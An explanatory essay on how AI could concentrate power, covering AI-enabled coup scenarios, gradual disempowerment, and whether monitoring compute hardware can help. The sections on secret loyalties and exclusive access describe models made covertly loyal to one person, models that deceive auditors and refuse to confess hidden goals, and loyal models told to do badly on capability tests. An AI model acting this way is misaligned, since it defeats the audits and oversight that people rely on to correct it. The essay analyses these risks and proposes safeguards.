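# AI, the concentration of control, and the monitoring of new computing hardware

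## How control over AI could become control over society, and why hardware is watched

Power is concentrated when one person or a small group can impose decisions on society that others cannot effectively check. Rulers, generals and company heads have so far needed large numbers of people to carry out their decisions, and those people could argue, stall, talk to a journalist or quit. Artificial intelligence (AI), meaning computer systems that do tasks commonly thought to require intelligence, may reduce that need. The most capable AI runs on thousands of specialised chips in large data centres, so some researchers propose monitoring the chips to learn who holds the computing capacity.

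Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, follow the sociologist Max Weber in defining power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, even when others resist. They call power concentration "extreme" only if it meets three conditions: AI enables a small group to gain power, the group uses that power to disempower a majority of people, and the arrangement becomes so entrenched that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it. The plain term "power concentration" also covers cases where the power is temporary or its holders use it well.

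Accountability is the duty to explain decisions to someone who can see the facts and can correct, punish or remove the decision-maker. Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, describes it in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers possible consequences essential, because without them the actor is merely supplying information. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can expose mismanagement and leave it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

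### A benefits office with one official

Suppose a benefits office employs two hundred case officers, and a senior official wants to stop payments to people from one district. She has to tell the officers to do it. Some will ask for the legal basis, some will comply slowly, and one may call a newspaper. Then the office replaces the officers with an AI system, which the official configures. She can now cut off the district by changing a setting, which applies to every case from that night on. Her legal authority is the same as before, but she no longer needs the cooperation of two hundred people.

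How bad this is depends on what checks remain outside the office. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026), a study of human rights in the European Union, calls concentrated power most problematic where people cannot understand a decision, negotiate conditions, change providers or obtain review. A benefits claimant cannot change providers and has little bargaining power. The claimant must therefore rely on explanation and review, which both require someone outside the office who can inspect the settings. The larger worry is that the same arrangement could exist in tax collection, policing and the army at once, extending control beyond one office and across society.

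Part of this happened decades ago with ordinary software. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces the history of the Dutch agency that gives students grants and loans. Its officials once had wide discretion. They could grant a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head decided that a student he saw arrive by car could pay for his own education. The agency began using computers in the mid-1960s. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than press a button to accept the computer's proposed decision, and after a new law in 1986, a person assessed an application only if the student objected. The discretion had moved to the people who designed the system and chose how to turn vague legal terms into code.

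Bovens and Zouridis also describe benefits of this change. Staff at the agency could no longer look out of the window to see who came by car, and research on comparable agencies found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems fully supported them. The designers still faced some checks. For example, an administrative court rejected the way they had coded the rules on travel expenses. But automation had replaced many small discretionary powers with one large one, and Bovens and Zouridis asked to whom its holders were accountable. They limited their claim to agencies that process thousands of cases under detailed if-then rules, and left open whether teaching, nursing or policing would change in the same way. AI might extend the change to work that such rules could not capture.

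### The argument in six premises

The worry about AI and the proposal to watch hardware belong to one chain of reasoning. Each of its premises can fail separately.

1. AI can do the work, and take the decisions, for which institutions now need people. Scenarios of AI-enabled coups, in which a small group seizes a state with AI in place of human supporters, test this for soldiers and officials. The case of people losing influence without any coup tests it for workers, taxpayers and voters.
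2. Whoever directs the AI directs that work. The coup scenarios test this too, since they turn on whom a military or government system obeys.
3. Few actors can afford the most capable AI. The record of the leading developers in 2026 bears on this, and on who could check them.
4. The capacity depends on hardware. Efforts to count chips and computation test how closely.
5. Outsiders can observe the hardware. The same counts test this, as do chips that report their own location and use.
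6. New kinds of hardware might escape observation. Brain-inspired chips and computers that use living neurons are the test cases, and two attempts to oversee an immature technology bear on whether rules can arrive in time.

*Extreme power concentration*, an essay from the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, notes that the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and that Amazon needs 1.5 million to operate. Leaders of such undertakings have to convince a great many people that the project is good, or at least tolerable. How soon AI could remove that constraint is very uncertain. In a survey that the essay cites, AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but a 50% chance of fully automated labour only by 2116. These answers to two similar questions are almost seventy years apart, so neither date is very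 reliable. The argument requires only that AI replace the people whose refusal now acts as a check, however, and in an army or a ministry they could be a small share of the workforce. Stead and Hobbs similarly argue that heads of state have always relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials who could turn on them, and that loyal AI systems could take over much of that coalition's role.

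The premise about direction fails if AI systems do not do what their directors want. They might refuse unlawful orders because developers trained them to follow the law, which 80,000 Hours lists among the promising remedies. They might also pursue aims that nobody chose, and could end up with the power themselves. This section concerns concentration of power among humans, including cases where the technology works exactly as its operators intend. 80,000 Hours warns that human concentration of power and loss of control to AI cannot be cleanly separated, because many scenarios involve both. In the benefits office, the official's decision to cut off a district is human concentration of power. If the system started refusing claims in pursuit of an aim nobody chose, and nobody could correct it, that would be loss of control to AI, though the claimants might not be able to tell which had happened.

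The evidence on cost is firmer. 80,000 Hours cites an estimate that Grok-4, the most expensive model up to that time, cost $480 million to train. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a 2025 estimate of how businesses use large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) when they connect their own software to them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google accounted for 88% of that use. The supply chain behind the models is also concentrated. According to Stead and Hobbs, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of global AI computing capacity.

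For control to pass from three competing sellers to one ruler, something more has to happen. One developer's AI might speed up that developer's research until rivals cannot catch up, or a government might merge the leading projects. 80,000 Hours concedes that neither may happen. The feedback from automated research could prove weak, competition could keep strong models available to everyone, and electorates, civil society and the media will try hard to keep the power they have. The host of an 80,000 Hours podcast raised much the same doubt with Rose Hadshar, who wrote the essay, asking whether checks and balances would prevent all this and whether the story depends on extreme assumptions about the speed of AI progress. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) reasonably argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment, and that anyone who predicts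 either has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. It adds that wide diffusion of powerful AI is not automatically safe either, since it raises the question of whether anyone could monitor it.

Experts take the risk seriously. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts in late 2025 over three rounds, in which participants saw one another's reasons and could revise their answers. Power centralisation ranked among the five most severe of 24 risks. On average, the experts who rated it gave an 18% chance that it would cause catastrophic harm by 2030 if organisations and governments carried on as before, with a confidence interval from 12% to 25%, and an 11% chance if they took pragmatic countermeasures. Of the whole panel, 23.5% named it among their top three concerns. The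 estimates cover much more than the chance of a dictatorship, because the category included the unfair distribution of AI's benefits and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. They are also summaries of beliefs that nobody has calibrated against events.

### Compute, training and inference

Compute is the computing capacity that developers use to train or run AI systems. In training, a program works through vast amounts of data and adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, until the model performs well. Inference is running the finished model, for example when a chatbot answers a question. A single training run takes far more computation than a single answer, but models give many answers, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) judged in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that most AI compute already went to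 inference. Training capacity determines who can build a leading model. Inference capacity determines how many copies can work at once, and therefore the size of the AI workforce that could replace the two hundred officers.

Computation is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. Each is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on decimal numbers. Total FLOP, which measures how much computation a task took, is easily confused with FLOP per second, which measures how fast a chip or group of chips works. An American executive order of October 2023, no longer in force, required reporting for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations in total and for clusters of chips capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second. A cluster running at 10²⁰ operations per second would take 10⁶ seconds, or about twelve days, to perform 10²⁶ operations. A cluster a tenth as fast would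 fall below the cluster threshold but could still complete the same training in about four months.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why compute is easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI. Large-scale AI is detectable because it takes thousands of chips in data centres that draw a lot of power. Chips are physical, so a supplier can withhold them. Their performance can be measured fairly objectively. A handful of firms dominate key steps in their production. Data, algorithms and trained models have none of these properties, since anyone with access can copy them. Someone who stole a leading model would still need a great deal of hardware to run it a million times.

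Compute is only a rough proxy for what a model can do, as Sastry and colleagues acknowledge. Better algorithms get more out of the same chips, and some specialised systems are dangerous even with little compute. The four properties also describe today's hardware, and future hardware may not share them. A chip that needed far less power would be harder to detect, and a computer grown from living cells would not come from the same few factories. But either would undermine monitoring only if it could both escape the methods that work on ordinary chips and run AI capable enough to help someone gain power.

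### Seeing capacity and holding its owners to account

If every premise about observation held, a regulator could know how many advanced chips a company owns, where they are and perhaps how hard they are working, but not what the company had decided to do with them. A cloud provider may also own the chips while another firm rents them and a government department uses the result, so identifying the owner does not show who directs the work. In the benefits office, a meter on the servers would read much the same before and after the official changed the setting.

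Knowing the decision would not be enough either. Bovens separates transparency from accountability because open information can help a forum do its work but does not create one. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, was an automated system that raised debts against welfare recipients based on averaged income. According to the report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, yet the government persisted until November 2019. People could see the harm for about three years before anyone stopped it, even in a democracy with working courts. In 2020 the government settled a class action and decided to reduce the averaged debts to zero. Prime Minister Albanese, in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, quoted the commission's verdict that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". According to iTnews' *Robodebt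 report calls for automated decision-making review body*, the commission's proposed remedies included a clear path to review for the people affected and access for independent experts to the system's rules.

Hardware monitoring supplies neither of those, but it does identify large holders of computing capacity. Saeri and colleagues surveyed a panel of experts, who rated this group (companies that provide compute, cloud services and data) among the least vulnerable to AI risks and assigned it comparatively low responsibility for addressing them.

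Monitoring AI hardware could also concentrate power in the government that does it. Bovens traces the word "accountability" to the decades after the Norman conquest of England, when William I required property holders to render a count of what they possessed, which his agents entered in the Domesday Books. The count served the king, and the word only later came to mean that citizens hold the authorities to account. A national register of AI chips would resemble William's census more than a parliamentary inquiry, since the government would learn what companies hold but nobody would gain a new way to question the government. 80,000 Hours notes that closer government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for a company to seize power and easier for officials to do so. Sastry and colleagues include the centralisation of power among the risks of governing compute. They would exclude small-scale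 computing from the controls and attach procedural safeguards to the rest.

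## A small group seizing a state with AI

The fullest account of how an AI-enabled coup might happen is *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. They think a coup could happen even in an established democracy, and that the most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the companies or government projects that build the strongest AI. In each of their scenarios somebody decides to take or keep power, but people could also lose influence without a coup.

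### People who can refuse

Even dictators need soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse orders. Forethought mentions the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when President Nixon ordered the dismissal of the special prosecutor investigating Watergate. The attorney general and his deputy both left office rather than do it. The next official in line dismissed the prosecutor, but the refusals showed the public what Nixon was trying to do.

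Conventional coups can succeed with few people. In 1967, 60 soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin), and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. But such coups work only when the rest of the army stands aside, perhaps because it fears bloodshed, is confused about what is happening or believes the plotters have already won. Plotters in an established democracy cannot count on that, because soldiers there tend to support democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to do the same. AI could give plotters a force without those commitments. It could also do the work of people who go on strike after the coup, and eventually replace the plotters' own allies.

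A small group would need extremely capable AI to seize a state. Forethought considers systems that surpass top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. It accepts that no system came close in April 2025, but replies that many researchers and industry leaders find such AI plausible within five or ten years, and that safeguards have to be ready before it arrives. Progress has since been quick by at least one measure. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the length of task AI can complete on its own was doubling every seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. However, these are mostly software tasks, which are very different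 from commanding an army.

### Five billion workers or five million

Forethought illustrates how large an AI workforce could be with an estimate that by 2030 a project could run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each copy could work all 8,760 hours of the year, about 4.9 times the roughly 1,800 hours an average American works, so together the copies could do the work of roughly 5 to 50 billion people.

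The footnotes give a much wider range, from 5 million to 50 billion. They assume that a copy thinking at human speed would need between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, a range that reflects how little anyone knows about the amount of computation that would match a human brain. The number of copies is the project's total computing speed divided by the speed that one copy needs:

copies = total FLOP per second ÷ FLOP per second for one copy

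Forethought's two ranges are consistent if the total is about 10²³ FLOP per second, which is a thousand times the threshold above which the 2023 US executive order required companies to report a computing cluster. This total gives the following estimate.

| FLOP per second for one copy | Copies | Worker-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10 billion | 50 billion |
| 10¹⁴ | 1 billion | 5 billion |
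| 10¹⁵ | 100 million | 500 million |
| 10¹⁶ | 10 million | 50 million |
| 10¹⁷ | 1 million | 5 million |

The figure of 5 to 50 billion therefore holds only if one copy needs no more than 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. The calculation also rests on several other assumptions:

- AI gets as much useful work out of each operation as the brain does. If it needs ten times as many operations, every number in the table falls by a factor of ten.
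- The project uses all of its chips to run copies. If it keeps half of them for training new models, the workforce halves.
- The copies always have something useful to do. Limiting them to human working hours would cut the result by a factor of five.
- Each copy is as productive per hour as an ordinary worker. Forethought thinks this is too low, and cites research in which a worker three standard deviations above the median was 25 times as productive.
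- The copies think at human speed. They could think ten times faster, but the same chips would then run only a tenth as many.

The estimate for the brain changes the result most, by a factor of 10,000. The assumption about efficiency is harder to bound because it concerns AI that nobody has built.

If AI could actually do the work, much of the argument would hold even at the lowest figure in the table, since five million workers would still be more than three times Amazon's workforce. But that figure does not support Forethought's stronger claim that AI of this kind could put more labour into military research, hacking and strategic planning than the whole world does today, "by orders of magnitude". About 20 million people work in research and development of every kind, so 5 million more would be a large addition but would not dwarf the world's effort unless the AI workers were also much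 more skilled.

The calculation also leaves out physical work, since a copy running in a data centre cannot guard a building. It is based on chips alone, so it cannot be used to estimate how many robot soldiers a plotter would have. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate, which could fall below $1 with mass production, but acknowledges that matching people at every task would require significant technical progress in robotics.

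### Systems that obey one leader

Forethought's first risk factor is that an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that are loyal to its leader. Forethought does not expect this by default, because there will be pressure to make AI follow the law, especially in government and the military. In its military scenario, tension with a rival power is rising and officials buy AI-controlled robots to replace soldiers. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey his orders. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when the two conflict. So in some situations the robots will obey his illegal orders, including orders that help him stage a coup.

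The civilian version happens more openly. A popular president announces that AI systems will work throughout the executive branch, prioritize presidential directives and only minimally check whether orders are legal. The media protest and officials resign, but the president goes ahead, and the courts allow it under pressure.

A leader may choose obedient AI systems simply to have subordinates who do as they are told, without planning a coup at the time. It is also hard to specify what a system should do other than obey. During a constitutional crisis, for example, two authorities may each claim legal authority, and a system that refuses every doubtful order would be of little use to an army. Plotters could also feed a system false information about recent events, or search for a legal loophole that a human officer would dismiss but that a system trained to follow the letter of the law might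 accept.

Military AI in 2025 followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for keeping within the law. That arrangement depends on having human operators. Once AI replaces them, somebody has to decide whether it may refuse an order that a general calls lawful. Forethought expects many people to be reluctant to allow such refusals.

### Secret loyalties and the attempt to find them

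A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition of an AI system to serve one actor while appearing to serve its stated purpose. It could put military AI under the control of someone outside the chain of command. Forethought describes how it might spread:

1. The chief executive of an AI company replaces employees with AI systems that follow orders.
2. The executive tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal. No human employee sees the instruction.
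3. That generation develops its own successors and gives them the same loyalty.
4. The company's models become the best available, so the military and its contractors use them to design autonomous weapons.
5. The weapons pass their security tests and enter service. Later, the executive orders them to seize power.

A few compromised models could be enough for a takeover, because a whole AI workforce could descend from them. Testing the weapons before buying them might come too late, since models already loyal to the executive could help the weapons pass. In April 2025, it would have been hard to give models such loyalties in secret. Developers could train only basic, easily discovered deception into a model, and the training took so much technical work that colleagues would probably have noticed. Researchers have, however, built models with hidden goals as demonstrations. The risk grows once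 AI does the technical work, because there may then be no human colleagues to notice.

An alignment audit is an investigation into whether a model has hidden objectives. Forethought bases its recommendations partly on *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), in which Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden objective. They asked four teams, who knew nothing about the objective or the training, to investigate the model. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read the replies, and it failed. The experiment involved only one model and four teams, but it supports Forethought's view that auditors need very extensive access. Ideally, Forethought would also give auditors the training code and its change history.

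*AuditBench* (2026) covers 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalty to a country. The researchers made 56 models, each with one of these behaviours, and trained them not to confess when asked. An AI agent then investigated the models with different sets of tools. Some tools that worked well when the researchers tested them separately did not help the agent find the hidden behaviour. The agent did best with tools that wrote many varied prompts for the model, although tools for examining the model's internal workings sometimes helped. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the model. The agent found a behaviour more easily if the model had learned it from documents rather than from examples of the behaviour itself, and stronger training against confessing made the search harder.

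So audits can find some hidden objectives, including loyalties. Neither experiment tested the case that worries Forethought most, in which the company hiding the loyalty has far better AI than anyone trying to find it. The researchers hid behaviours with methods that auditors at the time could understand. If a company with a large lead used its own AI to audit itself, the auditing systems could share the loyalty they were supposed to find.

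### Exclusive access and rival projects

A group with sole control of the strongest AI might not need to wait for governments or armies to adopt it. Forethought expects that fewer organisations will be able to build the strongest models, and that fewer people inside those organisations will be able to use them without restrictions.

A few companies may end up controlling the most advanced AI. One reason is that the cost of the most advanced models was rising by a factor of 2.5 a year. Another is that the first company to automate AI research might pull far ahead. Davidson gives a 40% chance that, in the first four months after full automation, better software alone would produce as much progress as the previous three years. In that case, a rival four months behind would have a far weaker system, with a gap roughly as large as the one between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

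Many employees at an AI company can use powerful models before the public can, including versions with few restrictions. As the models become more dangerous, the company has good reason to limit access. The chief executive might claim an exemption to work faster, and a head of state might claim one on grounds of national security. Researchers would lose their reason for access once AI did their jobs. The few people who still had access could then conceal how capable their systems were, for example by instructing a loyal model to do badly on tests.

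In Forethought's scenario, a company automates AI development and then most other work, including its own employees' work. It earns trillions of dollars and builds factories and general-purpose robots. When the government tries to break up the company as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to make many tiny drones, which attack key military and government officials. He declares himself acting head of state while the drones patrol the capital.

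Forethought accepts that a small group would struggle to take over a country if everyone had equally strong AI, and it gives reasons the field might stay crowded. In a dataset it cites, the most expensive models came from only four groups between 2000 and 2020, but from more than twenty after 2020. The computation needed to reach a given level of performance was falling by a factor of three each year, and theft might spread the best models. Forethought considers these reasons weaker than the ones for concentration. Its case is reasonable for the strongest models, because followers can reach last year's level with less computation, but the leader has moved on by then. However, a year's lead is decisive only if AI progress becomes very fast. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* similarly says that the first project's power depends on how fast, how large and how concentrated that acceleration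 is.

Experts disagree about whether a small group could use AI to seize a state, and Amadori and colleagues sort their views into three doctrines. Supporters of the "dominance" doctrine expect that the first actor with sufficiently advanced AI could easily neutralise all others. Under the "replacement" doctrine, AI takes over many human tasks but does not produce military technology that lets one actor prevail over everyone else. Supporters of the "extinction" doctrine also expect fast progress, but they think people will lose control of the AI, so no human plotter will stay in charge. Forethought replies that a coup could still happen, because people might use AI that only appears to serve them and hold power until the AI took it from them.

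Competition between companies is a better check on a company than on a president. Rival developers can watch one another for a secret military build-up, but they might all sell loyal AI systems to the same government.

### From the risk factors to a coup

The three risk factors can reinforce one another. In a Forethought scenario set in 2030, the United States merges its leading AI work into Project Prometheus, led by Dr Nathan Reeves. He gradually replaces the researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. As the systems approach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, he begins to fear that Pentagon officials will turn the technology into a weapon. An AI adviser that only he can use suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him. With the researchers replaced by obedient AI, there are no human staff to witness what he does. He gets the plan through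 his exclusive access to the adviser, and the secret loyalties would extend his control to institutions he does not run. Reeves does not start out wanting to rule the country, but he comes to distrust the people who are supposed to check him, which is probably a more common failing than wanting to be a dictator.

Forethought describes four new ways such a situation could lead to a military coup, and a fifth that resembles older seizures of power. The table lists each with a rule Forethought proposes to counter it.

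| Route | What has to happen first | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed chain of command | The military deploys AI that puts one person's orders above the law | No individual controls enough military AI to stage a coup |
| Secret loyalties in military AI | Compromised models help design or run weapons | Military AI comes from several independent projects |
| Hacking of military AI | Armies deploy autonomous weapons widely, and one group becomes far better at hacking than everyone else | Defenders use the strongest hacking AI to secure critical systems first |
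| Secret build-up of a new force | A group controls AI that can design and manufacture weapons | More than one government body oversees weapons development |
| Conventional coup or gradual removal of checks | Leaders gain loyal officials or far better political advice | Government AI does not serve partisan interests |

Forethought argues that one company's AI might design most of a military's weapons in a hurry, which could leave them with the same flaws. Shared flaws would make it easier for plotters to hack a great many weapons at once, a requirement that may make hacking look like the least plausible route. In Forethought's scenario, a president who faces opposition in the legislature uses hacking tools available only to a small group of senior officials to disable some military robots and impose martial law with the rest.

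Only the secret build-up and the conventional route could succeed without autonomous weapons in the state's own army. The conventional route needs the least new technology. A head of state could use AI to watch opponents, enforce laws selectively against them and find legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, while still holding elections. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* instead groups the threats by who would seize power, whether AI developers, military leaders or politicians. It also includes the possibility that a hostile foreign government might secure the loyalty of another country's military AI. The article draws largely on Forethought's work, so it should not count as independent support.

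### Rules for developers and governments

Many of Forethought's recommendations to developers concern the model specification, a document that describes how an AI system should behave and that developers train the system to follow. Forethought says the specification should require AI to obey the law and refuse to take part in a coup. It should also forbid AI from helping anyone bypass a company's security or insert a secret loyalty. Secret loyalties need a separate rule because inserting one may not be illegal.

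Developers would then have to test whether the rules hold. A single request may look innocent, because lobbying is legal and people look for software flaws to repair them. Forethought therefore wants companies to keep logs and review patterns over many sessions. Security has to work against the company's own senior executives as well as outsiders. Companies should also disclose what their models can do and how they use their computing capacity. Hardware monitoring could help check what they disclose about computing capacity, but it would not show whom a model serves.

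Governments should write these duties into contracts and laws, and build technical expertise in the legislature as well as the executive. For autonomous weapons, Forethought suggests two ways to divide command. Different junior officers could each control a small group of weapons, so that a general would still need the cooperation of people who can refuse. Alternatively, a large group of weapons could act together only if several people approved the order. Forethought also recommends a remote off-switch that does not depend on the AI's judgement and, more tentatively, a ban on using autonomous weapons against a country's own citizens.

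Forethought recommends that several independent groups have access to powerful AI, but that how widely developers share a capability should depend on what it can do. Strategic advice should usually be available to everyone, since it helps opponents as much as leaders. Hacking tools should go first to the people who protect critical systems. Employees and auditors should have the tools for AI research, so they can recognise a sophisticated secret loyalty in an AI system. Developers should not share military capabilities widely, but more than one branch of government should oversee those capabilities. 80,000 Hours also recommends broad sharing, but warns that this carries risks.

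An AI system that follows the law may still have to decide what the law requires. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, Davidson suggested that AI systems follow the law and company rules, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. Reporting an order requires less judgment from the AI than refusing it, because people then decide whether the order was lawful. Reporting works only if those people can act on what they learn.

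Forethought gives several reasons to build safeguards even though a leader who wants to seize power could remove them, which it calls a real risk. A government cannot by itself rewrite the terms on which a company sells AI, and people who would lose information or a share in decisions have a reason to resist the removal. Safeguards that barely slow down work are harder to abolish in the name of efficiency. Some leaders may also be opportunists. A chief executive might never think of a coup until an unrestricted AI system points out that it would serve his goals and supplies a plan. Nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power, so even powerful people have reason to support protection against it.

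The point about contracts is weakest against a head of state who already controls the legislature, since he could change the law or find a more willing supplier. The claim about opportunists is a plausible guess about how leaders think. The last argument gets weaker over time, because people who support the rules while unsure who will be ahead will stop once they can see, which is a good reason to adopt the rules early.

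### One AI project or several

Some people in the United States have called for a national AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. In this debate, a project is "centralised" if only one organisation does pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. Safety rules that apply to several companies, or a requirement that they get a regulator's approval for training runs, do not count as centralisation.

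Forethought argues that developing AI in a single project would increase the risk of a coup. Outsiders would know much less than the project about how to create and detect secret loyalties, so they could not check its systems properly. There would also be no other project of similar strength whose AI could monitor those systems. With no competitors, the project would have less reason to share its best models. The government and the army would also depend on one supplier, so a hidden loyalty or security flaw could affect all their AI systems at once.

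There are also serious arguments for centralizing AI development. Hadshar and Davidson (2024), in *Should there be just one western AI project?*, note that one project would give thieves fewer places to attack and might reduce racing among Western developers. Critics of having several projects make the security argument more strongly. They argue that an attacker needs to break into only the least secure project, and that each additional project employs more people who might leak or spy. *AI centralization and the one ring* deliberately focuses on the dangers of concentrated power, but concedes that separate developers may find it harder to coordinate on high safety standards.

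If centralising made the American project faster, its lead over China might grow so large that racing declined, or China might speed up in response. Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad. Their best guess was that it would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, and they preferred work that would help whether or not development was centralised.

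Much of the disagreement comes from how people rank the dangers. Those who think people are likely to lose control of AI will accept more concentration if it lets a project be careful. Those who expect AI to do what its operators want will worry more about the operators. For people in other countries, dividing power among several American companies may not help much if the United States still dominates.

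One compromise would allow a single project to do all the pre-training but forbid it to do anything else, such as selling services or using its models for lobbying. Several private companies would develop its models further and compete for customers. This arrangement would end racing within the West at the most expensive stage, and nobody could charge the world monopoly prices for the finished systems. But the project would still have the strongest models before anyone else, and it isn't clear that anyone could reliably stop it from using them.

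## People losing influence without any coup

The coup scenarios all need someone who wants power and gets it through obedient AI, secret loyalties or exclusive access to the strongest systems. People could also lose influence gradually through many ordinary decisions, as firms buy AI that costs less than their staff and ministries automate one office after another. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that this could happen without a sudden jump in what AI can do, and without any AI system turning against its owners. Each system could do what its owner asked while people as a whole lost the ability to steer the economy, the state and their own culture.

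### Why firms and states need people

People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or boycott a company. Kulveit and colleagues think another kind of influence, which nobody exercises on purpose, may matter more. Firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so both have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and content. This influence is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

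In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of economic output, and workers have received close to 60% of output for over a century. People earn much of what they spend by working, and their spending gives firms a reason to produce what they want. If AI did most of the work, workers would lose most of this income. Without redistribution on an unprecedented scale, households would have less to spend and firms would have less reason to serve them.

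Earlier machines took over narrow tasks such as weaving or arithmetic, and workers moved to more complex ones. AI may be able to do the complex tasks too. Kulveit and colleagues include a simple model in which wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, then collapse before it has taken over the last. If the model is right, several years of rising wages would not rule out a later collapse.

Employers would have strong reasons to replace people with AI. A firm that insisted on human approval for every decision would be slower than its competitors. Employers also pay taxes and follow labour laws when they hire people, while few such rules apply to AI. Even the expectation of automation makes replacement easier, because students and companies stop investing in skills that they think AI will soon replace.

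States have also depended on people. Kulveit and colleagues cite historical research linking public education and wider political rights to governments' need for skilled workers and motivated soldiers. Their main evidence for what happens without that need comes from rentier states, which live largely on income such as oil revenue. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and the government can spend the oil money on keeping the army and the elite loyal. A state that lived on taxes from AI companies might come to resemble a rentier state. AI police and soldiers would further reduce people's influence even if nobody planned a coup, since a government that can predict and stop unrest has less to fear from ignoring people.

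*Position* (2026) uses the same comparison to argue that governments should tax tokens, the small pieces of text that language models process, before they lose their reason to look after citizens. It also claims that most people in Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, which is hard to believe of the two Gulf states. Those two are better evidence that a government can keep its citizens fairly comfortable without giving them much say. A government that relied on the token tax would also be living on AI revenue, and that kind of dependence is what makes rentier states a warning.

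The argument about culture is the least developed of the three. Ideas have always needed people to spread them, so an ideology that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the unstable and sometimes hostile personality of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, the posts entered the training data of later models, and a few lines of prompting could bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies. This shows that a pattern can persist in AI systems without anyone wanting it to. But people did most of the spreading, because they found Sydney fascinating, so the case is weak evidence about a culture that no longer needs people.

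### How one loss leads to another

People who lose their economic influence might still use their political influence to get it back. For example, voters could demand that the government tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this would move the problem from the economy to the state. The government would no longer depend on citizens for tax revenue, so they would lose leverage over it just as they came to depend on it for their income.

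Other remedies have the same weakness. A government that regulated AI-made news and entertainment to protect its citizens would also gain power over what they read and watch. Strengthening democracy instead would leave the state more exposed to AI's influence on public opinion. Companies that profit from replacing people with AI could also spend some of the profit on lobbying and advertising, as the tobacco industry did for decades.

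Kulveit and colleagues describe a milder outcome, in which people are richer than today but have little influence over what the economy produces or what the state does, and a severe one, in which AI-run businesses outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many cannot afford necessities, which could eventually lead to extinction. The milder outcome follows fairly directly from the argument about labour and taxes. The severe one is much more speculative because it also requires that people lose their property and any state support, and that nobody with power wants to keep them alive.

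### A few people in charge, or nobody

80,000 Hours starts from the same loss of economic influence but expects it to benefit particular people. In its invented scenario, a company called Apex AI automates AI research in 2029. The US government, fearing that China will overtake it, places all American AI development under a council of officials and executives. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems, data analysis and AI advisers.

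By 2032, AI companies generate most federal tax revenue. The president proposes to block a merger between Apex and its rival Paradox. The merged company would control 60% of the computing capacity used for American AI. The council's economic models predict collapse if he blocks the merger, so he drops the plan. People who ask their AI assistants about the merger hear that it serves the national interest, but most of those assistants are Apex or Paradox models. By 2035 the executives could openly seize control, but they don't need to, because their systems draft the proposals, evaluate the options and filter what other council members learn.

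Elections continue in this scenario, but a few executives make the important decisions. 80,000 Hours expects too few people to be in charge, and Kulveit and colleagues point out that the debate usually concerns power passing to a small group of humans. They argue that much of it could pass to AI systems instead, and fear that eventually nobody, including the executives, will be in charge. AI might work too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise, and some systems might effectively own themselves. An executive who slowed down to stay in control would lose business to one who did not.

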